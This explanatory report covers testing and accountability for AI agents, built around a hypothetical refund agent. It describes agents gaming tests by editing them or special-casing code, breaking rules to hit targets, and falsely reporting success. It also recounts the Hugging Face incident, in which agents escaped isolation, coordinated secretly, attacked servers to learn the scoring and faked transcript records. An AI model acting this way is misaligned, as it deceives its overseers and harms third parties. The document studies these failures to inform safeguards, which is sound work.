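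Zhong and colleagues made cheating easier to identify by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, so that no one could pass honestly. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had violated the specification.

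On 349 tasks from large code bases, GPT-5 cheated to pass 76% of the versions with one altered test and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On 103 shorter problems with one altered test, it did so only 2.9% of the time. Some models edited the tests although this was forbidden, and others wrote code that gave the required answer only in the tested case. Stronger models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models in the experiment cheated less than an older one.

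These models date from 2025, so the percentages don't describe current ones. The experiment also shows that cheating is hard to find by reading traces. Language models checking the traces caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the large code bases. One accepted an agent's claim that it was keeping the program compatible with older versions, although the task was to stop preferring the old behaviour.

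*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, placing 43.4% under doing more than the user asked and 6.0% under reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users can easily miss a successful cheat, so these figures can't show how common either problem is.

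### Breaking a rule to reach a target

The shop's instructions might forbid the agent to close unsolved tickets but also require it to close 95 tickets by evening. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios built around such conflicts. In one, an agent has a target of inviting 50 patients to a clinical trial and must invite only those who meet the medical criteria, but only 30 of the 55 patients qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or alter the other patients' records.

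Each scenario came in two versions. One ordered the agent to reach the target, while the other only mentioned that success depended on it. A panel of language models then read each run and judged whether the agent had intentionally broken a rule. The share of runs judged to include an intentional violation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok-4.20, and was at least 25% for nine of the 12 models.

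Of 473 complete pairs of runs, agents broke a rule in 159 when the prompt ordered them to reach the target and in 139 when it only mentioned the target, so softening the demand would have prevented only some of the violations. The setting sometimes mattered much more. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when doing nearly the same analysis for a grant renewal.

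Li and colleagues also had the models judge their own runs. Seven of the 11 models with violations recognised at least 82% of them as unethical, so ordinary error is an unlikely explanation for most of these runs. However, a model that recognises a violation afterwards may not have identified it during the run. Incomplete goals remain a partial explanation, since a prompt that requires 50 invitations often leaves out what to do when only 30 are possible.

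The results come from a stress test with invented scenarios, so they don't show how often agents break rules in ordinary use. No person checked the judges' verdicts. Even the score of zero for Claude Opus 4.7 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9% on such scenarios.

A trace can also show that an agent responded well to pressure. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) grades traces on a scale that starts at zero for a "justified refusal", in which the agent recognises that the task conflicts with a constraint and puts the constraint first.

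### Which remedies reduce cheating

Several experiments measured cheating or misconduct with and without a remedy. In the table, the figures for programming come from Zhong and colleagues. Those for cybersecurity come from Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, and those for ethical dilemmas from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. The tests differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful:

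| Remedy | Tested on | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5, short programming problems | 92% | 1% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5, large code bases | 66% | 54% |
| Clearer instructions | 22 models, cybersecurity tasks | 33.0% | 8.5% |
| Tests hidden from the agent | Large code bases | 38% on average | Near zero |
| Permission to report failure | GPT-5, large code bases | 54% | 9% |
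| Training on examples of good behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4, ethical dilemmas | 22% | 15% |
| Training on examples that also give reasons | Claude Sonnet 4, ethical dilemmas | 22% | About 3% |

Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy, but their effect varies widely. In the programming experiment, the loosest instructions told agents to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told them to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. In the cybersecurity experiment, warnings and a list of prohibited shortcuts reduced cheating on average, but it rose in four of the 22 models.

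Hiding the tests had the largest effect on the large code bases, but agents also did worse on honest tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance on honest tasks and prevented them from editing the tests, but they could still write code to fit a particular test. The shop's random check of five tickets works like a hidden test, since the agent can know that every ticket needs a remedy but not which ones an employee will check.

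Letting an agent report failure gives it another way to finish. In the experiment, an agent that found an error in the task could end the run by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human help. This worked well for GPT-5 and for o3, whose rate fell from 49% to 12%, but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on tasks without errors fell only slightly.

The shop's scoring must not penalize the agent for handing over a ticket. If only closed tickets count, the agent misses out on a point with every handover. If the shop instead gives one point for a solved ticket, none for a handover and minus one for a false closure, agent A gets 70 and agent B gets −20.

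### Training on reasons and values

A provider can also try to change what the model does when its instructions don't cover a situation or the check is weak. Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its assigned goal through serious misconduct. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the assistant behaved well, but this lowered the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included an explanation of why the assistant refused, the rate fell to about 3%. Adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

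The researchers then used a different kind of training data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of cases that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit, whereas training on test-like cases had raised test scores without a matching improvement in the audits. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well lowered the rate of one form of misconduct from 65% to 19%.

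Seven months later, Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general assessment, which did not involve repeating the experiment, is consistent with the finding that training on test-like cases helped little elsewhere, but it raises doubt about how widely the better methods work.

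Other evidence is mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that the best training methods against ten measurable failures, such as deception, also helped on a held-out benchmark and in longer audits. Those failures already had good tests, which many everyday shortcuts lack. Anthropic says it has applied the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 rarely or never broke rules in the scenarios with targets, but neither result isolates the effect of this training. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

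The dilemmas involved serious wrongdoing, which a model may recognise more easily than a ticket closed too early. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards it. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to worse misconduct. Providers therefore also have to repair the tests and rewards they use in training.

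This kind of training comes with the model the shop chooses. It may help with cases the specification leaves out, but the shop can't know in advance which ones.

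## Whether testing can keep up with components that change

The refund agent that a shop tests in spring may differ from the one it runs in autumn, because the agent's model, instructions or notes may have changed. Comparing the old and new model weights doesn't show whether the agent still refunds the right item, so the shop has to run the agent to find out.

### Testing by running the agent

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, describes the usual method. Developers collect a reference set of tasks, each with a clear test of success, and run the agent several times on each because its behaviour varies. A set of 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures is enough to start with. For an agent that handles claims, the set should also include claims it should refuse, because otherwise an agent that paid every claim would get full marks.

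Where possible, code checks the final state, because an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. For the family with the cracked lamp, the test would look for a single $120 payment in a copy of the shop's payment system. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers didn't expect. The supervisor's approval is an exception because it has to come before the payment, and checking that order requires the trace.

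Code can't judge whether a reply explains the refund clearly. A second model can grade replies against written criteria, but the shop should first compare its grades with those of employees. Simple agreement is misleading here. If 2% of replies are bad, a grader that passes everything agrees with the employees 98% of the time. The shop should instead measure c, the share of bad replies that the grader catches, and f, the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. If the grader then flags a share g of all replies, the estimated share of bad ones is

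(g − f) / (c − f)

With c at 80%, f at 5% and g at 6.5%, the estimate is 2%, and about three-quarters of the flagged replies are fine.

Tests contain mistakes too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the listed answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the errors and used a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Developers therefore need to read the traces of failed runs before they blame the agent.

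Some problems appear only with real customers, so the shop still needs to check a random sample of closed tickets and count repeat complaints. This monitoring finds a mistake only after it has reached a customer.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the agent passes all of n independent runs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

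(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. Fifty clean runs support only the claim that the error rate is below 6%, and 300 support a rate below 1%. A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a month could have 300 clean runs and still make nearly ten mistakes a month.

The bound covers only inputs like those tested. If none of the 300 customers sent a photo, the shop can't use the result to judge how the agent handles photos. Repeating the same few messages is also less informative than testing as many different ones. Suppose the shop runs ten messages 30 times each and sees no errors. If the agent always gets a given message right or always gets it wrong, the shop has only ten observations, and the upper bound on the share of messages the agent gets wrong is 26%.

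Runs also aren't independent if they share files or other leftovers from earlier runs. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at the records of earlier attempts. Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment.

Comparing two versions takes even more runs. If an update doubles the rate of wrong refunds from 2% to 4%, the shop would need about 1,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level.

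The shop also can't reject every update that fails even one test. An agent that succeeds on each test 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of passing 50 in a row, so this rule would block most updates that are no worse than the current version. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which tests to run, instead checks for regressions in groups of related cases. The shop might track damaged goods, late deliveries and refused claims separately, since an overall average could hide a decline in one of them.

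Running 300 test cases would cost about $21 at the τ-bench cost of about seven cents each, but grading them would cost $600 if each took $2 of an employee's time. Testing every update is therefore affordable mainly where code or a well-checked model can do the grading.

### Small changes with distant effects

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gives the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" for systems that learn. A learned model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter how much all the others matter. Changing the training settings or the choice of data can also have this effect.

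Each of the refund agent's replies can depend on anything in its context, so a new sentence about kettles could change how it handles lamps. Even a correction can do harm. Suppose the order tool returns prices without tax, and the instructions tell the agent to add it. If someone fixes the tool to include tax, the agent will add it twice.

A tool's description can matter as much as its code. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a description made GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often, though the tool itself had not changed. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that making a tool's description false reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool, though they analysed only one model, Hunyuan-3-High, in this detail. A tool with a false description still runs, so the agent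 gets no error message.

A new model version changes far more at once. Suppose the old version handles 90 of 100 complaints correctly and the new one handles 93. The new version may have fixed seven of the old one's errors but failed on four complaints that the old one handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call those four cases negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new one gets wrong, here 4/90, or 4.4%. In their study of updates to small open models, the older versions solved between 43 and 125 tasks in one programming set, and each update lost between 10 and 17 of them.

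Updating a model that grades results can also change its grades. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same prompts for judging how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared their grades with people's. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini under the simpler of two prompts, exact agreement with people fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one collection and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. Across both, 28.0% of judgements went from right to wrong. Under a prompt that split the judgement into several questions, agreement rose on both collections, but 11.5% of judgements still went from right to wrong. A smaller update, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, reversed only 2.3% of judgements under the simpler prompt.

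These models graded search results rather than acting as agents, so the percentages don't apply to refunds. But the results do show why a shop shouldn't update its agent and its grader at the same time. If the scores fell, the shop couldn't tell which one had gotten worse.

Sculley and colleagues' principle is a warning about what might change. The refund tool's $200 limit and the state machine's code for adding up prices work the same way whichever model the shop uses. The more decisions the shop puts in code, the fewer it has to retest when the model changes.

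*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of tests based on important cases and past failures. Developers rerun it whenever the model, the prompt templates or the document collection changes, then accept the update or roll it back. They can also keep using an old model version until they have tested the new one. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping frozen versions like this, but warn that they go out of date and that several versions take more work to maintain. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran older models beside newer ones because updates broke its agent's workflows.

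Failures can be hard to reproduce because the model may choose differently the next time. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a way to replay a recorded run, with new code at selected points and recorded results everywhere else. If a missing check let the refund agent pay twice, the shop could replay that run against the repaired tool. The method worked on six recorded failures, a small test. A replay that uses the model's recorded choices also can't show what a new model would choose.

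### How Anthropic traced missed information

In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude a Research feature, in which a lead agent plans an investigation and starts other agents that search in parallel. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the developers began with about 20 test queries. These were often enough at first, when one prompt edit might raise the success rate from 30% to 80%. A model graded the answers, and people looked for problems it missed. They noticed that the agents preferred websites written to rank high in search results over better sources such as academic papers.

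Users then reported that the agents were "not finding obvious information". The developers couldn't tell whether the agents were writing bad search queries, choosing poor sources or running into tools that failed, because any of these could leave the same gap in an answer. They added tracing to the live system, which let them find and fix the causes. They also tracked patterns in the agents' decisions, without monitoring the contents of individual conversations.

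Updates caused a different problem. Research agents can run for a long time, so at any moment some are in the middle of a task, and replacing their prompts or tools could break their work. Anthropic therefore kept both the old and new versions running while it gradually moved traffic to the new one.

A refund agent waiting over the weekend for a supervisor could likewise finish under the version it started with. But if the shop lowers the threshold from $200 to $100 on Saturday, the payment tool should apply the new limit to both versions immediately.

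Anthropic's account is good evidence that traces helped the developers find the faults. It doesn't show how much the answers improved, because Anthropic published no failure rates from before and after the repairs.

### Agents that change while in use

Developers at least know when they release an update. Some agents also change between releases, in four main ways:

| Mechanism | What changes | What the shop can undo | What it must retest |
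|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Notes that the agent writes and later reads | Restore an earlier copy of the notes | Tasks that use the notes, also after a change of tool or model |
| Rewritten skills | Instructions and scripts that the agent reuses | Restore the previous version of the skill | Earlier uses of the skill, and other skills that work with it |
| Automatic prompt optimisation | The wording of instructions or tool descriptions | Put the old wording back | The reference set, plus cases the optimiser never saw |
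| Further training | The model's weights | Return to the old weights, if someone kept them | Everything the agent does |

None of these steps recovers money that the agent has already paid out.

**Stored memory.** Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what happens when a tool changes after an agent has learned to use it. They built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was called `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. Some agents completed one task and then a similar one, on either the same version or the other. Nobody told them about the change, and the service accepted outdated calls without an error. Other agents did only the second task. The table shows how often six models succeeded at that task. Incomplete documentation gave the range of a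 value, such as priorities from 1 to 4, but not which end was highest.

| Agent's experience | Incomplete documentation | Complete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| Still valid | 100% | 100% |
| Out of date | 23% | 26–49% |

Experience helped agents while the tool stayed the same but harmed them once it changed. Experienced agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. When the documentation was complete, the agent reported success in 347 of the 348 runs that failed after a change. If the shop's payment tool switched from dollars to cents, an agent that remembered entering 120 for a $120 refund might pay the family $1.20 and tell them the full amount was on its way.

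Announcing the update raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch raised success to 91% with complete documentation and 69% without, but more than doubled the number of model calls. Testers can also miss the problem if they write the agent's memories for it. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task by hand and included a step that checked the result, the agents copied the check and succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 46% when the earlier task was their own work.

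The services were artificial, and the agents ran in a very simple harness. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) reports another experiment, in which agents lost about 36 points on the first task after a change but recovered most of this by the fourth. They recovered less fully when the tools had changed, remaining 8.69 points short. A shop might accept three or four bad drafts while an agent adjusts, but probably not three or four wrong payments.

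Replacing the model can also affect how well old notes work. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the existing notes, completely rebuilding the indexes used to search them, and keeping the original records so that a later model can write the notes again.

**Rewritten skills.** An agent that improves a skill for one task may break it for others. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) attaches about eight tests to each skill, drawn from its past successes and failures. A rewritten skill that passes them all replaces the old version. The agent may try to repair one with minor failures, but one with too many serious failures is discarded at once. The tests stay fixed during the repair, so the agent can't adjust them to suit its edit. Across three benchmarks, the method raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points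 and lowered accuracy on new ones by 0.8 to 1.5.

Yi and colleagues also prove that, if the tests never give a wrong result, the average loss on old tasks can't exceed the share of tasks the tests leave uncovered. Their tests covered 71% to 89% of tasks, so a loss of 11 to 29 points is still possible under the guarantee. The guarantee applies to one skill at a time, so two rewritten skills can each pass their own tests and still fail when the agent uses them together.

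In automatic prompt optimisation, a program tries many wordings of a prompt and keeps whichever scores best on a set of tests. Its score may be due to luck. If 50 wordings all have a true success rate of 80%, and their results are independent, there is a 44% chance that at least one passes all 20 tests in a set of 20. The shop should therefore test the chosen wording on new cases.

An agent needs to be tested again when its model changes. In *SkillAdam* (2026), instructions optimised with GPT-5.5 kept an average of 76% or 81% of their score, depending on the method, when the smaller GPT-5.4-mini used them unchanged. Some of that loss is probably due to GPT-5.4-mini being a weaker model.

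Some optimisers rewrite the tools as well. In an airline task in *AT-AT* (2026), a customer's eligibility for a refund depended on comparing two times, and the agent responded differently once a tool returned the comparison. Rewording a tool's description can't add a missing calculation. But an optimiser that can edit code could also edit the $200 check, so the shop should put that check where the optimiser can't change it.

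**Further training.** If further training gives a model an unwanted behavior, the shop can't find and delete it in the weights the way it can delete a bad note. It has to go back to an earlier set of weights or train again. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 14 used models without further training. Teams said such training takes a lot of work and that they have to repeat it when the underlying model changes.

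Training on an agent's own cases adds a feedback loop. If the refund agent wrongly rejects claims without a photo and the shop treats every closed case as a good example, the next version will learn to reject them too. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping some of the data free of the model's influence. Employees could handle a random share of complaints, and the shop could train the agent on their decisions.

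An agent that saves a note after every refund changes slightly each time, and the shop can't do 300 test runs before the next customer. The shop could hold the new notes back, test them together at the end of the week and load them only if they pass. The agent would learn more slowly, but every customer would deal with a version the shop had tested.

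## Who should answer when an agent departs from its goal

Even a version of the refund agent that has passed every test will sometimes make a mistake. Suppose it confuses two order numbers and sends the family's $120 to a stranger, and the family moves abroad on Friday without the money. The shop, the company that trained the model and the employee on duty can each blame someone else.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

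The word covers at least four questions, which can have different answers:

| Question | For the misdirected $120 |
|---|---|
| What caused the harm? | The agent requested the payment, and the payment system made it |
| Who is to blame? | Perhaps nobody, or a manager who saw this mistake in testing and released the agent anyway |
| Who owes an explanation? | The shop, which holds the trace, and the provider if the trace points to the model |
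| Who owes compensation? | The shop, which owed the family a refund whoever handled it |

Unlike blame, compensation often doesn't require fault. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window by accident normally pays for it. After a failure, people also expect an account of what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex systems make it harder to work out who was responsible.

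### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody can fairly answer. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.
2. Nobody who builds or operates a learning machine can predict or control everything it does.
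3. So nobody is responsible for some of its actions.
4. Society will go on using such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

With an ordinary product, the instructions for use determine who has control. For example, the manufacturer is responsible if a candle explodes, but someone who burns down the house while using a normal candle is responsible for the fire.

Matthias then considers a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, so society bears the loss. In a second case, the vehicle steers itself and learns from experience which ground is easy to cross. It can fall into a hole without the technician having given a bad command. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle based its decision on what it had learned on Mars.

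The refund agent fits this argument fairly well, since nobody at the shop wrote a rule for the cracked lamp and the provider's engineers had never heard of the shop. But Matthias was most concerned about machines that keep learning in use, and this agent learns only in the sense that it may keep notes.

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Someone's lack of control over an agent is a good reason not to blame them, but a much weaker reason to leave the family without its $120.

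### Choosing to deploy something unpredictable

The shop can't predict each of the agent's decisions, but it did decide to use the agent. Matthias anticipated part of this reply. In another of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. He accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point and doubts that a safer alternative always exists. He also thinks statistics don't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost optimally doesn't rule out an error.

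Error statistics help a business decide whether to deploy an agent. A shop that expects about ten mistaken refunds of $120 each month doesn't know which customers they will affect, but it can set aside $1,200, check payments against orders and give customers a person to call. Perhaps nobody is to blame for one misdirected payment, but the shop still has to answer for running a system that makes ten such mistakes a month, especially if it has no way to find them.

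This reply is weaker when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. A shop that measured a 1% error rate on refunds wouldn't learn from it that the agent might send customers' addresses to strangers. The reply also assumes that people could choose not to use the agent. Matthias thought society couldn't do without learning machines for tasks such as planetary exploration, but a shop can have its employees handle refunds.

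*The Start Button Problem* (2025) distinguishes delegating a task from starting a machine. A person who is given a task normally accepts it and takes on responsibility for carrying it out. Starting a machine involves no such acceptance. If using the refund agent is more like starting a machine, responsibility stays with the shop. The paper also discusses a view on which using the agent does count as delegation, but the shop remains responsible because the agent is pursuing the shop's goals.

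### Many hands and the nearest person

Often no single person makes the decision to deploy. The provider's engineers trained the model, a contractor wrote the order search, a developer at the shop wrote the instructions, and a manager approved the release. The search may return two similar orders, which is harmless until a model has to choose between them. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in computing. When many people contribute to a failure, it is hard to find one who both caused it and was at fault. She did not think this excused everyone.

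The problem of many hands and Matthias's gap need different remedies. In his examples, nobody has enough control to prevent the harm. At the shop, several people each have some control, and together they could have prevented the mistake. The shop can therefore make one named person responsible for checking how the parts work together.

Without such a person, the blame may fall on the nearest operator, even if they had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone". The operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

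The supervisor who approves large refunds could end up in this position. Suppose 300 requests arrive in a 7.5-hour working day, which leaves 90 seconds for each. If 2% of the requests are wrong and the supervisor catches 80% of those, the supervisor still approves about one wrong refund a day.

### How much control supervisors have

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, borrow the term "span of control" from research on organisations, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They want to know how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They also warn that checking long records and switching between cases make errors harder to detect.

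In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. For the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice these errors for some time and expect that others remain.

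This wasn't a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how often reviewers miss errors. A refund request is much easier to check than a transcript of that length. But even specialists who were looking for problems, with roughly $400,000 worth of free model use, had to trust analysis they couldn't fully check.

Approval also means little if the reviewer has no time to object. During the break-in, the agents asked one another for permission before some actions. One agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied. A shop that paid every large refund unless the supervisor objected within a minute would have a record of consent but little supervision.

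A supervisor has real control only if they have enough information and time to judge a request, and the authority to refuse it. If a shop gives the supervisor 90 seconds to review each refund request, the supervisor should answer for approving an obviously wrong refund, and the shop should answer for errors that nobody could find in that time.

### Three ways to assign responsibility

One proposal is to trace responsibility through the specification, as Díaz and colleagues suggest for code that agents write. The shop would first ask whether the agent broke its instructions or the instructions left something out. This helps locate a fault, but it also gives people a way to escape responsibility. A manager could write "never pay the wrong customer", do nothing to enforce it, and point to that sentence after every mistake.

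Another proposal assigns responsibility for each layer of the system to the party that controls it. The provider answers for how it trained the model and what it told customers about the model's limits. The contractor answers for the order search, and the shop for the instructions, the permissions and the release. This keeps Matthias's principle that responsibility requires control. However, each party may find that its own layer worked as intended even though the layers failed in combination.

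A third proposal leaves responsibility with whoever delegates. The shop pays the family and can then try to recover the money from the contractor or the provider. The family doesn't have to find out whose layer failed, which it has no way to do.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that when agents delegate tasks to people or other agents, the delegation has to include authority, responsibility and accountability as well as the work itself. In their framework, a delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify the result, and divides a task that is too hard to verify into smaller ones. The two sides agree beforehand on monitoring, penalties for a breach and compensation for cancelled work.

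Tomašev and colleagues are especially concerned about long chains of agents. If one agent passes a request to a second, which passes it to a third, each may comply because nothing in the request is clearly forbidden. A small misunderstanding at the start can then spread through the whole chain. They want agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it. They also want stricter "liability firebreaks" for actions that nobody can undo. These are proposals for future systems. A penalty is effective only if a person or company behind the agent has to pay it.

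The three proposals are compatible because they suit different questions. Leaving responsibility with the delegator works well for compensation, since the injured person then has one party to turn to. Control over each layer is a better guide to blame. The specification helps most with explaining what happened, because investigators can compare the trace with it.

### If the agent deleted the shop's orders

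Suppose a manager asks the agent to clean up duplicate orders, and it deletes the whole order database. The hosting company keeps the backup in the same account, so the backup disappears too. The instructions said never to delete a live order.

The specification was clear on this point, so rewriting it wouldn't help much. The shop's developer had more control, because they gave the agent a login that could delete the database when the agent only needed to mark duplicates. The hosting company could have kept deleted data for a week. The model's provider could have trained it differently to make such a mistake less likely, but couldn't rule it out.

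How much the developer is to blame depends on what the developer knew. A developer who knew the login allowed deletion took an obvious risk. If the hosting company's documentation described the login as suitable for routine edits, much of the blame shifts to the company. In either case, the shop owes its customers their refunds and has to reconstruct the orders from bank records and emails.

A supervisor watching the agent would probably have been too slow to stop the deletion. Tomašev and colleagues contrast deleting a database with flagging an entry in it, which is easy to undo. The shop could let the agent flag duplicates freely and have an employee delete them after checking that a separate backup exists.

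### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

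OpenAI set the goal by giving the agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. The instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898.

OpenAI also set the permissions. It gave the agents a shared login to an internal service for installing software, and allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do. It switched off the filters that block hacking in those products because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It also designed the isolation that was supposed to keep the agents from reaching the internet or one another, but they used the shared service to do both.

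People at OpenAI had several chances to intervene:

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken over the shared service. They rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed |
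| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't notice |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, connect its agents to the break-in and disclose it |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as a warning that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". This is the kind of case Matthias had in mind. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, and nobody could have predicted its exact course, since it relied partly on security flaws unknown at the time.

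His argument doesn't cover the decision to resume on 7 July. By then OpenAI had evidence that agents in this evaluation had broken out of their limits and taken over an internal service, which was enough to recognise the risk of another breakout without predicting its route. But no single group seems to have had all the relevant information. The company reports that the leaders of the July response were unaware of the message board and its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. This is a problem of many hands, which an organisation can reduce by making sure that such warnings reach the people who decide.

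The on-call staff would be the easiest to blame, because their advice on 27 June was wrong in hindsight. OpenAI now plans to clarify who may pause or end an evaluation, which suggests this wasn't clear enough before. If the staff lacked the May team's information or clear authority to stop the run, blaming them would make them a moral crumple zone.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which one did. This behaviour is evidence about the effects of training, and OpenAI had trained both models. The agents can't repair Hugging Face's systems or compensate the company.

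Assigning responsibility by layer therefore places most of it with OpenAI, which was the provider, the deployer and the tester. Others controlled smaller parts, but none of them chose to run the evaluation. ExploitGym's developers wrote the impossible tasks. The shared service and Hugging Face's systems had security flaws, and some Hugging Face users had left passwords or access tokens exposed. The specification is a less complete guide to responsibility. The agents broke a clear instruction, but OpenAI also acknowledges that they had difficult tasks "without a safe exit".

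OpenAI's later tests suggest that it could have controlled the models better. Using the instructions and harness from its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The tests are preliminary, and the company ran them itself, knowing what to look for.

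Whoever is to blame, Hugging Face has the strongest moral claim to compensation because it never agreed to take part in the test. Its legal claim may differ.

OpenAI has explained much of what it should. It published a 37-page report and let outside investigators read the agents' reasoning. But Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact prompt. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so most of what the public knows about who could have stopped the agents comes from OpenAI.

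An explanation also depends on reliable records, and some agents tampered with theirs. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts. The ones they noticed were all small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler changes. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. A deployer can reduce this uncertainty by having tools keep their own records where the agent can't reach them. The shop's payment system, for example, should log each refund itself.

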